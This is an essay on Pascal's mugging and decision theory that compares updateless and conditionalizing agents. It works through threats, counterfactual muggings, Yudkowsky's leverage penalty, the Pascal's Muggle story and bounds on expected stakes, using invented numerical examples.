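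Her past self's utilities decide the matter, but many people would doubt that they should count at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but has since lost the wish. He seems to have no reason to start writing poems now. Pettigrew thinks that past selves can have a claim on us when we benefit from sacrifices they made. This fits the violinist, who can play well only because she gave up her evenings as a girl to practise. It gives less support to a childhood wish that required no sacrifice.

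The result here also depends on how the utilities of earlier and later selves are put on a common scale. If the later selves' utilities were all twice as large, music would be worth 9.4 and the bank 10.6, and the violinist should change careers. Comparing two stages of one life may be easier than comparing two moral theories, because a toothache will probably feel about as bad to the violinist at fifty as at twenty-five. But this helps set the scale only if toothaches matter to her as much at both ages.

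A further objection is that her choice determines which later self's values are counted. Suppose a course of therapy would make her delighted with any job, so that her later self would value working in the bank at 20. The average for the bank would rise to 10.6, so by this rule she should take the therapy and the job. Some people would call this wise, while others would say she had lowered her standards to get a better score. The teenager who chose the beach had the same incentive.

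It also matters whether the weights change as she gets older. If she always gives the most weight to her current self, her overall utility function changes from year to year, and she may pay to undo her own plans, like the person with the football ticket. She avoids this if she sets a permanent weight for each age. But then the weighted average is a utility function that never changes, and her changing tastes are among the facts it takes into account.

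Parfit's best-known case of changing values makes it hard to accept giving weight to the utilities of a person's later self. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. If his middle-aged self's utilities have enough weight, he should not sign. He could give that self no weight because he despises what it will value, but then his later values would count only as far as his present ones approved of them.

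## When prior and posterior disagree about paying a mugger

The young nobleman binds his older self because he expects that self to have the wrong values. A person might also want to bind a later self whose values are good but whose beliefs a clever stranger has swayed. Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet because of what the mugger told him. If he had decided beforehand how to answer muggers, and had stuck to his earlier credences, it seems he might have kept it. An updateless agent does both, so one might hope that nobody could mug it.

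Whether this hope is justified depends on how the mugger's behaviour is connected to the agent's policy. The numbers used here to test it are invented, except those credited to particular writers.

### An ordinary offer

In the small offer, paying is worth 4 by the posterior, and the policy of paying if asked is worth 0.4 by the prior, which is 4 times the 0.1 chance that anybody asks. If refusing is worth 0, and the agent's policy affects neither the chance of an offer nor anything that happens without one, then

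EU(pay if asked) = P(asked) × EU(pay, given that someone asks)

The chance of being asked is positive, so the prior and posterior expected utilities of paying have the same sign. This is a simple case of the agreement theorem. If Pascal had thought he had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting his mugger, the policy of paying would have been worth only 0.000099 happy days in advance. That is still more than refusing, which was worth nothing, so an updateless Pascal also pays.

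Anyone who hopes a fixed prior would keep him from paying the mugger is probably confusing a policy of paying when asked with handing over the money before anyone has asked. Paying beforehand would be a bad bet by the prior, but an updateless agent who pays only when asked counts the cost only in the worlds where somebody asks.

The mugger's request might even make Pascal less confident that the man has the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, and argue in a footnote that someone with vast powers would be much less likely to bother with a wallet than someone without them. If so, the request is evidence that the mugger is lying. Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the man has the powers, and thinks that one in 1,000 men without them would ask for his wallet this way, but only one in a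 million men with them would. After hearing the request, his credence falls to about 10⁻¹⁹. A promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is then worth 0.1, and paying is worth −0.9.

An updateless Pascal also refuses to pay, without revising anything. By his prior, the chance that the man has powers and asks is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻²², and the chance that he has none and asks is about 0.001. The policy of paying is worth 10⁻²² × 10¹⁸ − 0.001 = −0.0009. If the mugger promises 10²⁰ days instead, and Pascal's credence doesn't fall any further, both versions of Pascal pay.

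It is also hard to defend paying by appealing to the long run. Someone who accepted the small offer from 1,000 unconnected strangers could expect about ten of them to be genuine, for a total gain of 4,000. But Pascal would almost certainly lose however often he paid. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* imagined someone who spends all the money in the world on ten-dollar offers, each with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward, and calculated a 94.08 percent chance of running out of money before winning. Another commenter pointed out that the attempts may not be independent, because if magic does not exist, no number of payments will win the reward. The near certainty of losing does not change the expected utility of paying, so it gives neither kind of agent a reason to refuse.

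### Threats aimed at people who would pay

The two methods can disagree when a mugger chooses his victims by how they would respond. Suppose someone who would pay has a 0.5 chance of receiving a threat, and someone who would refuse has a 0.001 chance. Paying costs 1. If the victim refuses, the mugger inflicts a harm of 500 with probability 0.01, so refusing has an expected loss of 5.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Expected cost once threatened | Expected cost in advance |
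|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |

An agent who conditionalizes on the threat pays, because once the threat has been made, refusing has the higher expected loss. An updateless agent refuses, because before any threat is made, a policy of refusing has an expected loss a hundred times smaller than a policy of paying. Of 100,000 people who would pay, about 50,000 are threatened, and they lose 50,000 units in total. Of 100,000 who would refuse, about 100 are threatened, and one of them suffers a harm of 500 units. Those 100 would still lose less on average by paying (1 unit each instead of 5), so Schwarz's view that a good disposition can lead to a bad act applies here too.

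But an agent who conditionalizes and foresees such threats can bind herself to refuse them, as the nobleman bound himself with his document, and doing so is worth up to 0.495 to her. She can also count the later effects of paying. If word gets around and brings her more than four further threats at 1 unit each, she loses more by paying than the 5 she risks by refusing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that if a person gives in to huge, unsupported threats, anyone can control that person by making up a big enough number. The two methods lead to different choices only when the agent had no chance to commit before the threat and paying would not encourage anyone else.

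The updateless agent's advantage also depends on the mugger being hard to fool. Someone who passes for a refuser but secretly intends to pay has only a 0.001 chance of being threatened, and then loses 1, so her expected loss is 0.001, a fifth of the expected loss from sincere refusal. A comment in *precommitting to paying omega* draws a comparison with nuclear deterrence, where hiding how rational one is can help, and notes that such concealment is useless against Omega because Omega predicts so well. Here, sincere refusal is better even against a much weaker predictor, as long as muggers see through the pretence more than about 0.8 percent of the time and then treat her as a payer.

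The case for refusing also assumes that threats against refusers are no more likely to be carried out than other threats. Anyone who threatens a person known to refuse has either misjudged the victim or wants to do the harm anyway. If all of them carried out their threats, the expected loss from refusing, judged in advance, would be 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, the same as from paying. The case for refusing therefore needs evidence about who makes threats that they do not expect to work.

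### When a commitment to refuse is too expensive

The commitment to ignore blackmail that *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends against Yudkowsky's mugger works for the threat above, but not for larger ones. In general, an agent who maximizes expected utility by the prior refuses only if

P(threat if it refuses) × expected harm < P(threat if it pays) × cost of paying

Suppose the mugger threatens to destroy 10¹⁸ happy days, and the victim has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that he will do it if she refuses. The expected harm from refusing is then 100 days. With the same chances of a threat as before, the expected loss calculated before any threat is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 days from refusing and 0.5 from paying, so the updateless agent still refuses. If the mugger threatens 10²¹ days and her credence stays the same, the expected harm is 100,000 days. The expected loss from refusing, calculated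 before any threat, is then 100 days, so the updateless agent pays.

When the threat involves 3↑↑↑↑3 people, even a minute chance that muggers threaten people who would refuse outweighs the benefit of deterring other muggers. That chance exists if a confused or malicious mugger might threaten everyone he meets. So once the stakes are large enough, an agent that maximizes expected utility by a fixed prior would not adopt a rule of never giving in to threats, unless muggers never threaten people who would refuse. An agent could still adopt the rule anyway, and many people would admire it for doing so.

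Updatelessness also helps against false promises, because being willing to pay can attract liars. In the small offer, the chance of meeting a liar was 0.099. Suppose instead that liars can tell who would pay, and that an agent who would pay has a 0.6 chance of meeting one, while the chance of a genuine offer remains 0.001 for everybody. The policy of paying is now worth 0.001 × 499 − 0.6 = −0.101, so an updateless agent refuses the offer.

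The agent who conditionalizes now gets unstable advice. If she thinks of herself as someone who refuses, she assumes that most liars have left her alone. Her credence that the stranger is genuine is then 0.01, and paying is worth 4. If she thinks of herself as someone who pays, her credence is 0.001 / 0.601, or about 0.0017, and paying is worth about −0.17. So she has reason to pay if she is sure she would refuse, and reason to refuse if she is sure she would pay. Choosing a policy by the prior avoids this problem, but paying would again be the better policy if the genuine reward were 1,000 instead of 500.

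### Offers from worlds that evidence has ruled out

Keeping the prior fixed can also make an agent easier to mug. Suppose a lottery machine drew sixteen random digits last night, and Pascal has seen that they were not all sevens. A stranger tells him that if they had all been sevens, he would have given Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days, provided he predicted that Pascal would pay him 1 today. The stranger now asks for the payment. Assume for now that he is honest and predicts perfectly.

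If Pascal conditionalizes, he ignores the stranger, because paying costs 1 and gets him nothing. If he chooses by his prior, the policy of paying is worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

to within a tiny fraction of a day. This is the same figure that Bostrom's mugger used, but this time Pascal knows for certain that he won't receive a single extra day. The case is a counterfactual mugging with a very lopsided coin. It does not depend on a mistaken prior either, since 10⁻¹⁶ was the correct chance of sixteen sevens.

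The stranger could replace the lottery with any hypothesis that Pascal once thought possible. If Bostrom's Pascal discovered that the Seventh Dimension did not exist, he could keep his wallet. An updateless Pascal who made the same discovery would still give the Seventh Dimension as much weight as before when choosing a policy. The stranger is also harder to expose than Bostrom's mugger, whose victim will know tomorrow whether any happy days have arrived. Nobody can check what the stranger would have done if the lottery had gone differently.

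However, an agent who conditionalizes can still be vulnerable to some muggers, because evidence rarely rules out a hypothesis completely. If an experiment reduced Pascal's credence in the Seventh Dimension from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻²⁶, he would refuse to pay a mugger who promised him 10¹⁸ happy days, but he would still pay one who promised 10²⁸.

Wei Dai has described a similar situation in which nobody asks for money. People once thought that our universe might support an unlimited amount of computation, and therefore an enormous number of lives, but the best estimates now suggest a finite limit. Dai imagines a deal made before those estimates between an egoist and a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness. The utilitarian would give the egoist his $1 million if the universe turned out to be small, and the egoist would give him $100,000 if it turned out to be vast. The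 utilitarian thought this was a good deal because resources would be far more useful to him in a vast universe.

Many people care about both total happiness and their own lives. Dai suggested that the utilitarian side of such a person might now have to act as if it had made this deal, and give up its influence in the small universe we seem to live in. He restates the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), but says that a total utilitarian may reject it for various reasons. Someone who conditionalizes has an obvious reason to reject it, since nobody actually made the deal and the vast universe no longer seems possible.

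The post then considers whether our decisions could influence other, much richer universes. Dai is unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He proposes that we first put ourselves in a position to work out the right thing to do, which is more modest than paying. That is sensible while the possibility is still open. In the lottery case, however, an updateless Pascal already knows how the draw came out, so further inquiry could help him only by showing that he had misunderstood his prior or what it implied.

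### Would the stranger ever have paid?

Few people would trust the stranger as they are supposed to trust Omega. Let h be Pascal's credence that the stranger would have delivered the reward after sixteen sevens. The policy of paying is then worth 100h − 1, so an updateless Pascal pays only if h exceeds 0.01. But the stranger can say that the reward would have been 10³⁰ days, and then any h above 10⁻¹⁴ is enough. As with the ordinary offer, Pascal's doubt about the mugger's honesty protects him only if it increases with the promised reward.

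A better reply is to ask how the stranger chose his hypothesis. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, people discuss an Omega who asks for money because some mathematical statement is false. One commenter thought it would be wrong to pay an Omega who searches for complicated false statements, even if the agent could not have told in advance that they were false. The reply was that paying might make sense if Omega chose the statements by a fair process equally likely to pick true ones, because a policy of paying would then do well on average.

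The same question applies to the lottery. If the stranger chose sixteen sevens before the draw, there was one chance in 10¹⁶ that he would have to pay. If he saw the result first and then picked a losing number, he would have picked a different one had the draw produced sixteen sevens. In that case he never has to pay, so Pascal loses by a policy of paying him. An updateless agent can therefore refuse many of these offers without giving up its fixed prior. But it still has to allow for some chance that the stranger chose fairly, and a large enough reward will make up for a very small chance.

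The stranger's speech also influences an updateless agent less than one might expect, because it does not change the agent's credence that he would have paid. It only identifies the situation the agent is in, and the agent's policy already specifies what to do there. The agent settled that policy by considering every world in its prior where somebody rewards or punishes its response to such a speech. It would have to do the same for every other situation, including ones where nobody asks for anything. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* said that people vulnerable to Pascal's mugger have "already been mugged by [their] own decision theory". The remark fits an updateless agent especially well, since it has to consider worlds that agents that update have stopped considering.

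### Whether rival hypotheses cancel the stakes

Hiller and Hasan defend expected utility theory by arguing that if a strange being might reward Pascal for paying, another might reward him for refusing. In their dialogue, a stranger interrupts the mugging and asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal declines and that one of the mugger's companions then promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for declining. They argue that the mugger's trick is to draw attention to the remote possibilities that favor paying but not to the similar ones that favor refusing.

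Hiller and Hasan would ignore a remote possibility only when it has a counterpart with the same probability and the same value. The slight chance that emissions from a drive will do serious harm still counts, because nothing equally likely on the other side makes up for it. They think the mugger's promise does have such counterparts. Some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to expect more from one group than from the other.

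The two sides must match closely for Pascal to keep his wallet. Suppose his credence is 10⁻¹⁶ that paying will bring him 10¹⁸ days, and 0.98 × 10⁻¹⁶ that refusing will. Paying is worth 100 − 1 = 99 and refusing is worth 98, so he pays. He refuses only if the second credence is more than 99 percent of the first. If the reward is 10³⁰ days, the second can fall short of the first by only about one part in 10¹⁴. Yudkowsky made this objection in his original post. Hiller and Hasan's mysterious stranger also concedes that if the two sides were not equal, Pascal might have to accept the offer.

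Hiller and Hasan have a good answer to the objection that it would be a coincidence if Pascal's credences in a reward for paying and a reward for refusing matched exactly. If his evidence for each is the same, he should have equal credences, just as he should for the two sides of an unfamiliar coin. But the mugger has promised to reward payment, and nobody has mentioned a reward for refusing. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which favours paying. Another replied that this general rule should not be applied to a man who opens with an outrageous claim for his own profit.

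Hiller and Hasan side with the second commenter in arguing that the mugger's request counts against him. That may tip the balance towards refusing, but it does not restore an exact balance. Suppose Pascal's credence in a reward for refusing is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Then refusing is worth 110 and paying is worth 99, so Pascal should be willing to sacrifice up to 11 happy days to avoid handing over a wallet worth one. He keeps the wallet, but he does so in the hope of a reward from someone he has never met, which is almost as strange as the mugger's reason for paying.

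An agent with a fixed prior must also consider rivals in worlds that the evidence has ruled out. In the replies to *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, the forum comment that introduced No-mega, one reader argued that once Omega has appeared, Omega almost certainly exists and No-mega almost certainly does not. Another objected that an updateless agent can't reason this way. A third answered this objection by arguing that a world with Omega alone should have a higher prior probability than one where Omega appears and No-mega is also watching, so the agent's choice should depend mostly on Omega.

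This may be right about Omega, but it makes cancellation less plausible in the lottery case. If a world with only a benefactor is more probable than one that also contains his rival, the rewards for paying will outweigh those for refusing. An updateless theorist who relies on this difference in probability to justify paying Omega needs another reason to refuse the stranger, such as doubts about how the stranger chose his hypothesis.

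A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* pointed out that someone who keeps giving money to frauds is likely to run out before meeting an honest mugger. Even by Pascal's own standards, his coins might do more good elsewhere. If he could spend them on a project with a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of producing 10¹⁸ happy days, keeping them for that project would be worth 200 expected happy days, and he should refuse the mugger. But tiny chances of enormous rewards would still determine how he used his money.

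### Refusing threats without paying for lost worlds

A convenient theory would refuse threats, as an updateless agent does, but ignore rewards in worlds that no longer seem possible. *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests one way to look for such a theory, by distinguishing what it calls all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the situation it is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, only other possible versions of the agent benefit, and whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the prior. The post notes that a decision theory can be updateless in all-upside cases without being updateless in mixed-upside ones.

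The lottery is a mixed-upside case. A threat from a perfect predictor is closer to all-upside, because a refuser never receives one and so has nothing to lose. With a less reliable predictor, a few refusers suffer, but people can check from experience how often this happens, whereas they can't check what the stranger would have done after a different draw. This seems a good reason to be more willing to refuse threats than to pay for rewards in lost worlds, although it doesn't give an exact rule for cases in between.

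An agent that uses everything it knows today to choose a policy for the future would commit to refusing the threats in the table, at an expected loss of 0.005. It would also ignore the stranger who asks for money because of last night's lottery. But suppose he makes the same proposal about tomorrow's lottery. The chance of sixteen sevens is still 10⁻¹⁶, so committing today to pay after a losing draw is worth 99. The agent therefore commits, and it pays when it sees the losing draw.

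One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded from similar reasoning that any agent able to modify itself will be driven towards full updatelessness. Others doubted that this could work once the agent is also uncertain about mathematics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results about when agents who maximize expected utility will keep their way of making decisions, including for several versions of updateless theory. These results concern whether an agent will stick to its policy, and do not show that its prior or utilities were reasonable.

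Tomorrow's lottery is a problem even for someone who always updates their credences, because the commitment looks worthwhile by credences that reflect all the evidence available when the agent makes it. Anyone who finds it absurd to give up a happy day on these terms must object to something other than the fixed prior: the credence that the stranger would deliver, the value of 10¹⁸ happy days, or the rule of multiplying the two.

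## Sceptical priors and what strong evidence does to them

In a reply to Bostrom called *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) compares Pascal's exchange with the mugger to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play it if they had to go first. Pascal went first when he said 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger then only had to name a number larger than 10 quadrillion.

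Baumann concludes that the credence should depend on the payoff. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he supports this only by calling a credence that ignores the payoff "extremely implausible". His conclusion seems fair, but to keep the expected value from growing, the credence must also fall as fast as the promise grows. If Pascal's credence in a promise of N happy days were 1 divided by the square root of N, a promise of 10¹⁸ days would have a credence of 10⁻⁹ and an expected value of a billion days. *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, a forum post, suggests without proof that credences should fall fast enough, because in so strange a situation, someone who claims to do ten times as much is at least ten times less likely to manage it.

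### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He proposed that what a random person claims to be able to do has little correlation with whether many people get hurt. Very few people can ever determine what happens to a huge number of others, so you should initially doubt that you are one of them. Under the resulting rule, which Yudkowsky called a leverage penalty, the prior chance that you are in a position to affect N people is about 1 in N.

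One can derive the rule by counting. Suppose a world contains M people, and at most k others have a decisive say in any one person's fate. There are then at most kM pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Anyone who decides the fate of N people is the decider in N of these pairs, so there can be at most kM/N such people. A person picked at random therefore has at most a k/N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) allows for ten occasions that settle a person's fate and ten people responsible on each, so k is 100. A factor of 100 hardly matters when N is enormous, so the examples here set k at 1.

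The penalty grows with N itself, not with the length of N's description, so a short description does not shrink it for a huge number like 3↑↑↑3. But the counting fails if a great many people each have a small effect on everyone's fate. One commenter imagined a mugger who runs a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of simulated civilizations one after another. In each, he offers a few people the chance to pay $5 to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. In that world, perhaps one person in a billion can affect a googolplex of others, so the penalty does not make the offer negligible.

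The counting argument is also about people, but Bostrom's mugger promised the happy days to Pascal himself, and a life of 10¹⁸ happy days could take place in a world with nobody else in it. A defender can count days instead, since only one of those 10¹⁸ days would be the day on which Pascal's choice settled all the rest. *Pascal's Muggle* similarly applies the argument to points in a network of causes, without mentioning people. However, counting people or days would not work against a mugger who promised one day of unimaginable bliss, because he would affect only one person and one day.

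### What evidence does to the penalty

Suppose the mugger claims he can help 10¹⁸ people, each worth one unit. The agent's credence is 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected stake is 1. He then produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, meaning it is 1,000 times more probable if he is telling the truth than if he is not. The credence rises to about 10⁻¹⁵ and the expected stake to about 1,000. Stronger evidence would raise the stake further, but naming a larger number would not, because the agent's prior credence falls in proportion to the number claimed. If he had said 10³⁰ people, the expected stake would still have risen from 1 to about 1,000.

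Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion has these effects:

| People at stake | Credence before | Credence after | Expected stake before | Expected stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | about 0.001 | 1 | about 10⁹ |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁹ | 1 | about 10⁹ |
| A googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | a billion in a googolplex | 1 | about 10⁹ |

An expected stake of 1 is still too generous to a mugger who has offered no evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* describes someone who assigns a credence of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for $5. On average that buys one life for $5, which is a good price. The buyer then haggles, offering a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, and still expects to save one life.

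Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with Solomonoff induction's penalty for complexity, which halves the credence for every extra bit of description. Suppose the mugger's story takes 40 bits. The second penalty is then about 10⁻¹², and the bare offer is worth a trillionth of a life. The mugger would need evidence of about a trillion to one before paying him could be expected to save even one person. This is a reasonable result, since he has to overcome the ordinary improbability of his story, and the number of people he mentions makes no further difference. (Yudkowsky also wants both penalties because expected utilities may fail to add up to any finite figure without them.)

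*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a prior of 1 in N is too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Billions or trillions of people may live over the coming centuries, so this prior puts humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming at one in billions or trillions. But that is the chance before we take account of who we are and when we live. Overcoming odds of a trillion to one takes only about 40 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around gets far more than that.

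Yudkowsky considers a more extreme case. If our descendants fill the galaxies within reach, the future might hold the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth would be responsible for whether it happens. The prior chance of being in that position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. If only early humans have experiences like ours, looking around the room provides enough evidence. If the future contains many simulations of early human life, those experiences are weaker evidence and our expected influence is smaller, though it may still be large.

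The *Notes* add a harder objection, which is that if there are infinitely many people, every one of them could affect N others, so the counting argument no longer limits anything. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity is the problem in this case. He may be right, but cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, and a rule for priors should not depend on the universe being finite.

### Pascal's Muggle

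The likelihood ratio of any evidence E for a claim C is P(E | C) / P(E | not C). The numerator is at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(E | not C). If the chance of hallucinating a scene when the claim is false is at least 10⁻¹², seeing that scene can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 10¹². Yudkowsky's upper limit on the likelihood ratio from everything a brain could take in over a century is far higher, a 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, but it is still negligible compared with a googolplex.

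In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, and the victim refuses, citing the leverage penalty. The mugger then tears open the sky and offers to rearrange the planets as well. The victim admits that the mugger may well have powers from outside our world, but says that no evidence could persuade him that a googolplex of lives depend on his $5. Yudkowsky calls this victim Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

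The Muggle is a physicist, and a few days later a colleague shows him simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He works out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, whose existence would depend on what we do now. He tells her the equations must be wrong. This is worse than his stubbornness in the alley, because he now rejects well-supported physics because of what it would let us do. He could instead accept the equations and conclude that he doesn't really live on an early Earth, but that is hardly better.

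Yudkowsky notes, however, that the Muggle's own credences implied he should have paid. The bottom row of the table applies to him. If he thought there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the sky open that day, seeing it multiplied his credence in the mugger's claim by at least a billion, and his $5 was worth at least a billion lives in expectation. A consistent agent would tell the mugger that he was almost certainly lying, but still hand over the money. It would react the same way to a promise of 3↑↑↑4 lives if the evidence were equally strong.

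This agent does respond to the miracle, and Yudkowsky finds its behaviour less stupid than the Muggle's. He is still uneasy about someone who sees the sky tear open and pays, while giving a credence of about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 to doing any good. Another reason for unease is that people use credences to predict as well as to choose. A physicist who gives the dark-energy equations almost no credence will keep expecting the next observation to contradict them.

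### Changing the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky would refuse the mugger's offer if it came without evidence, but he would reconsider his prior if the sky then opened. Someone who finds strong evidence for something they had called almost impossible should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, and also whether their original estimate was wrong. After seeing the sky open, Yudkowsky would pay the $5 and listen carefully to the mugger's account of how he should have estimated the probability.

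The imagined mugger replies that if Yudkowsky would take the claim seriously after seeing the sky open, he must already give it some credence, because evidence can multiply the odds by only a limited factor. Someone who would consider the claim as likely as not after evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion must now have a credence of about 10⁻⁹. If the claim involves 10¹⁸ people, the expected number of people at stake is already a billion, so the agent should pay on the promise alone.

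Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. Suppose you give a mathematical statement a credence of 0.5. Someone then shows you a lemma that plainly follows from your axioms and implies the statement, and you give the lemma and the statement together a credence of 0.9. You now give the two claims together more credence than you first gave the statement alone, but only because you hadn't seen what your axioms implied. He thinks he could discover a similar mistake in his prior by seeing a miracle, but not by merely imagining one.

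This is good advice for people, and Demski made a similar case for revising a prior that one has come to think was a mistake. But the advice doesn't specify how far to raise the credence, and it works only if the agent refuses to draw conclusions from how it knows it would react. Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified and calls the whole problem "wide-open". He wanted a prior that one could build into an AI, and an instruction to think again is not enough for that.

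Yudkowsky's critics mostly objected to changing beliefs to fix a problem about choice. One commenter called the penalty a kludge and said that when a theory of belief and a theory of choice together give absurd results, one of them is false and we have to find out which. Yudkowsky answered that the two penalties are at least consistent, because he could describe a reality that would make them true. In it, each possible universe has a share of existence that depends on how simple it is, and divides that share among its parts. Another commenter replied that nobody can test whether such a reality exists, so it is no guide to how an AI should treat tiny probabilities.

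*Pascal's Muggle Pays*, a 2017 reply, also calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and explains the same behaviour as a matter of policy. Paying for bare promises would encourage anyone with a story to ask for money. But opening the sky must cost far more than $5, so a liar could not profit by doing it, and the policy at that point would be to pay. One commenter pointed out that without a leverage penalty, the harm from encouraging liars is trifling next to even a minute chance that 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. That seems right, for the same reason that a policy of refusing threats became too harmful when the threats grew large enough. The reply's author conceded in response that before anyone meets a mugger, the credence that he is genuine "really is that low", which comes close to accepting the penalty.

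### How far evidence can raise the stakes

A general result shows how much protection any sceptical prior can give. Fix a policy, so that each world w has a definite utility U(w), measured from some agreed zero. Add up the utilities of all the worlds, ignoring minus signs and weighting each by its prior credence:

S = Σ P(w) × |U(w)|

This is the prior expected absolute utility. Ignoring the minus signs stops enormous gains and enormous losses from cancelling. Suppose S is finite and the agent learns E, which had a prior credence above 0. After conditionalizing, the new figure is

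S_E = Σ_{w in E} P(w) × |U(w)| / P(E) ≤ S / P(E)

The inequality holds because the sum over E leaves out some terms of the original sum, and none of those terms is negative.

In the small offer, the policy of paying if asked gives S = 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 499 = 0.598. The prior credence in hearing an offer was 0.1, so hearing one can raise S to at most 0.598 / 0.1 = 5.98. S reaches this maximum because all the gains and losses were in worlds with an offer. Learning something equally improbable but unrelated, such as the last digit of a stranger's phone number, would leave S at 0.598.

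Expected stakes that are small under the prior can therefore become large after surprising evidence. If S is 1 and the agent sees something that had a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected stakes can reach a billion. A more sceptical prior lowers S, but the agent still divides by P(E) when it updates. An updateless agent, which keeps its prior fixed, also pays if the miracle makes paying worthwhile and the conditions of the agreement theorem hold.

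The prior does limit how often the agent should expect this to happen. The average of S_E over all possible results of an observation, weighted by their probabilities, is S. The probability that the expected stakes will reach some level t is therefore at most S/t, because otherwise those results alone would push the average above S. So when S is 1, the agent's prior chance of evidence that raises the expected stakes to a billion is at most one in a billion. Somebody who meets such evidence twice in a year should suspect the prior. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to reconsider the prior after a shock. He similarly says that people with well-calibrated priors should not get ten-billion-to-one surprises until they are ten billion days old.

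### One bound for each state of knowledge

A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed a test that any acceptable decision theory should pass, and called it the Anti-Mugging Axiom. Let X be everything the agent knows at some time. For every X, there must be a number B such that, for every event E,

P(E | X) × U(E | X) ≤ B

The axiom puts "for every X" before "there is a B", so the bound can differ between states of knowledge, and the agent may discover that more is at stake than it thought. Reversing the order would give a single bound for every state of knowledge. If that bound were 1,000, the agent could never have a credence above 0.1 in anything worth 10,000, or above 10⁻¹⁵ in anything worth 10¹⁸, whatever evidence it saw. The commenter rejected a single bound because a theory should not rule out in advance a belief that might be true.

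But the axiom as stated is too weak, because the mugger can choose what the agent knows. Another commenter pointed out that a promise of n days puts the agent in a different state of knowledge for each n, and that the bounds for these states can grow without limit. The axiom's proposer saw no reason why they should, but they do for Bostrom's Pascal. His credence stays at 10⁻¹⁶ however many days the mugger promises, so a promise of n days is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × n. This value is finite for every n, so Pascal can satisfy the axiom after each promise, but the mugger can still make it large enough to get his wallet.

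The second commenter proposed to fix this by requiring that expected utility stay bounded when only the number in the mugger's statement changes. This puts the quantifiers in a more useful order, since each kind of evidence then has a single bound that holds for every number the mugger might name. The leverage penalty meets this condition. In the earlier table, the bound is 1 for a bare promise and about a billion once the mugger has produced his evidence, whether he mentions 10¹² people or a googolplex.

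A finite bound on the product of credence and utility can still be too high. One reader observed that if the bound were worth 20 happy years, muggers could take nearly everything the agent had. The proposer offered a stronger condition, that the product must shrink towards zero as the utility grows. Credence in a promise of utility N would have to fall faster than 1/N, so any large enough promise would be worth less than the wallet.

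*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues against such a steep fall because a mugger could get around it by splitting his offer. Suppose the credence in a promise of N units is 1,000/N². An offer of 10,000 units for 100 coins has a credence of 10⁻⁵ and an expected value of 0.1 units, so the agent refuses. If the mugger instead makes a hundred separate offers of 100 units for one coin, each has a credence of 0.1 and an expected value of 10 units, so the agent accepts them all, even though the total price and promised payoff are the same. But the agent seems to be misapplying the rule. An agent who knows that all hundred offers come from one man can treat them as a single promise of 10,000 units and refuse.

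### Dogmatic priors

Hanson tried to show that the penalty is what we should believe anyway. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a sceptical prior mainly because we need one to act. Its prior lowers the probability of a scenario in proportion to how much good or harm we could do in it, and gives zero probability to our having an infinite effect. Philosophers usually call this response dogmatic, and the post accepts the label.

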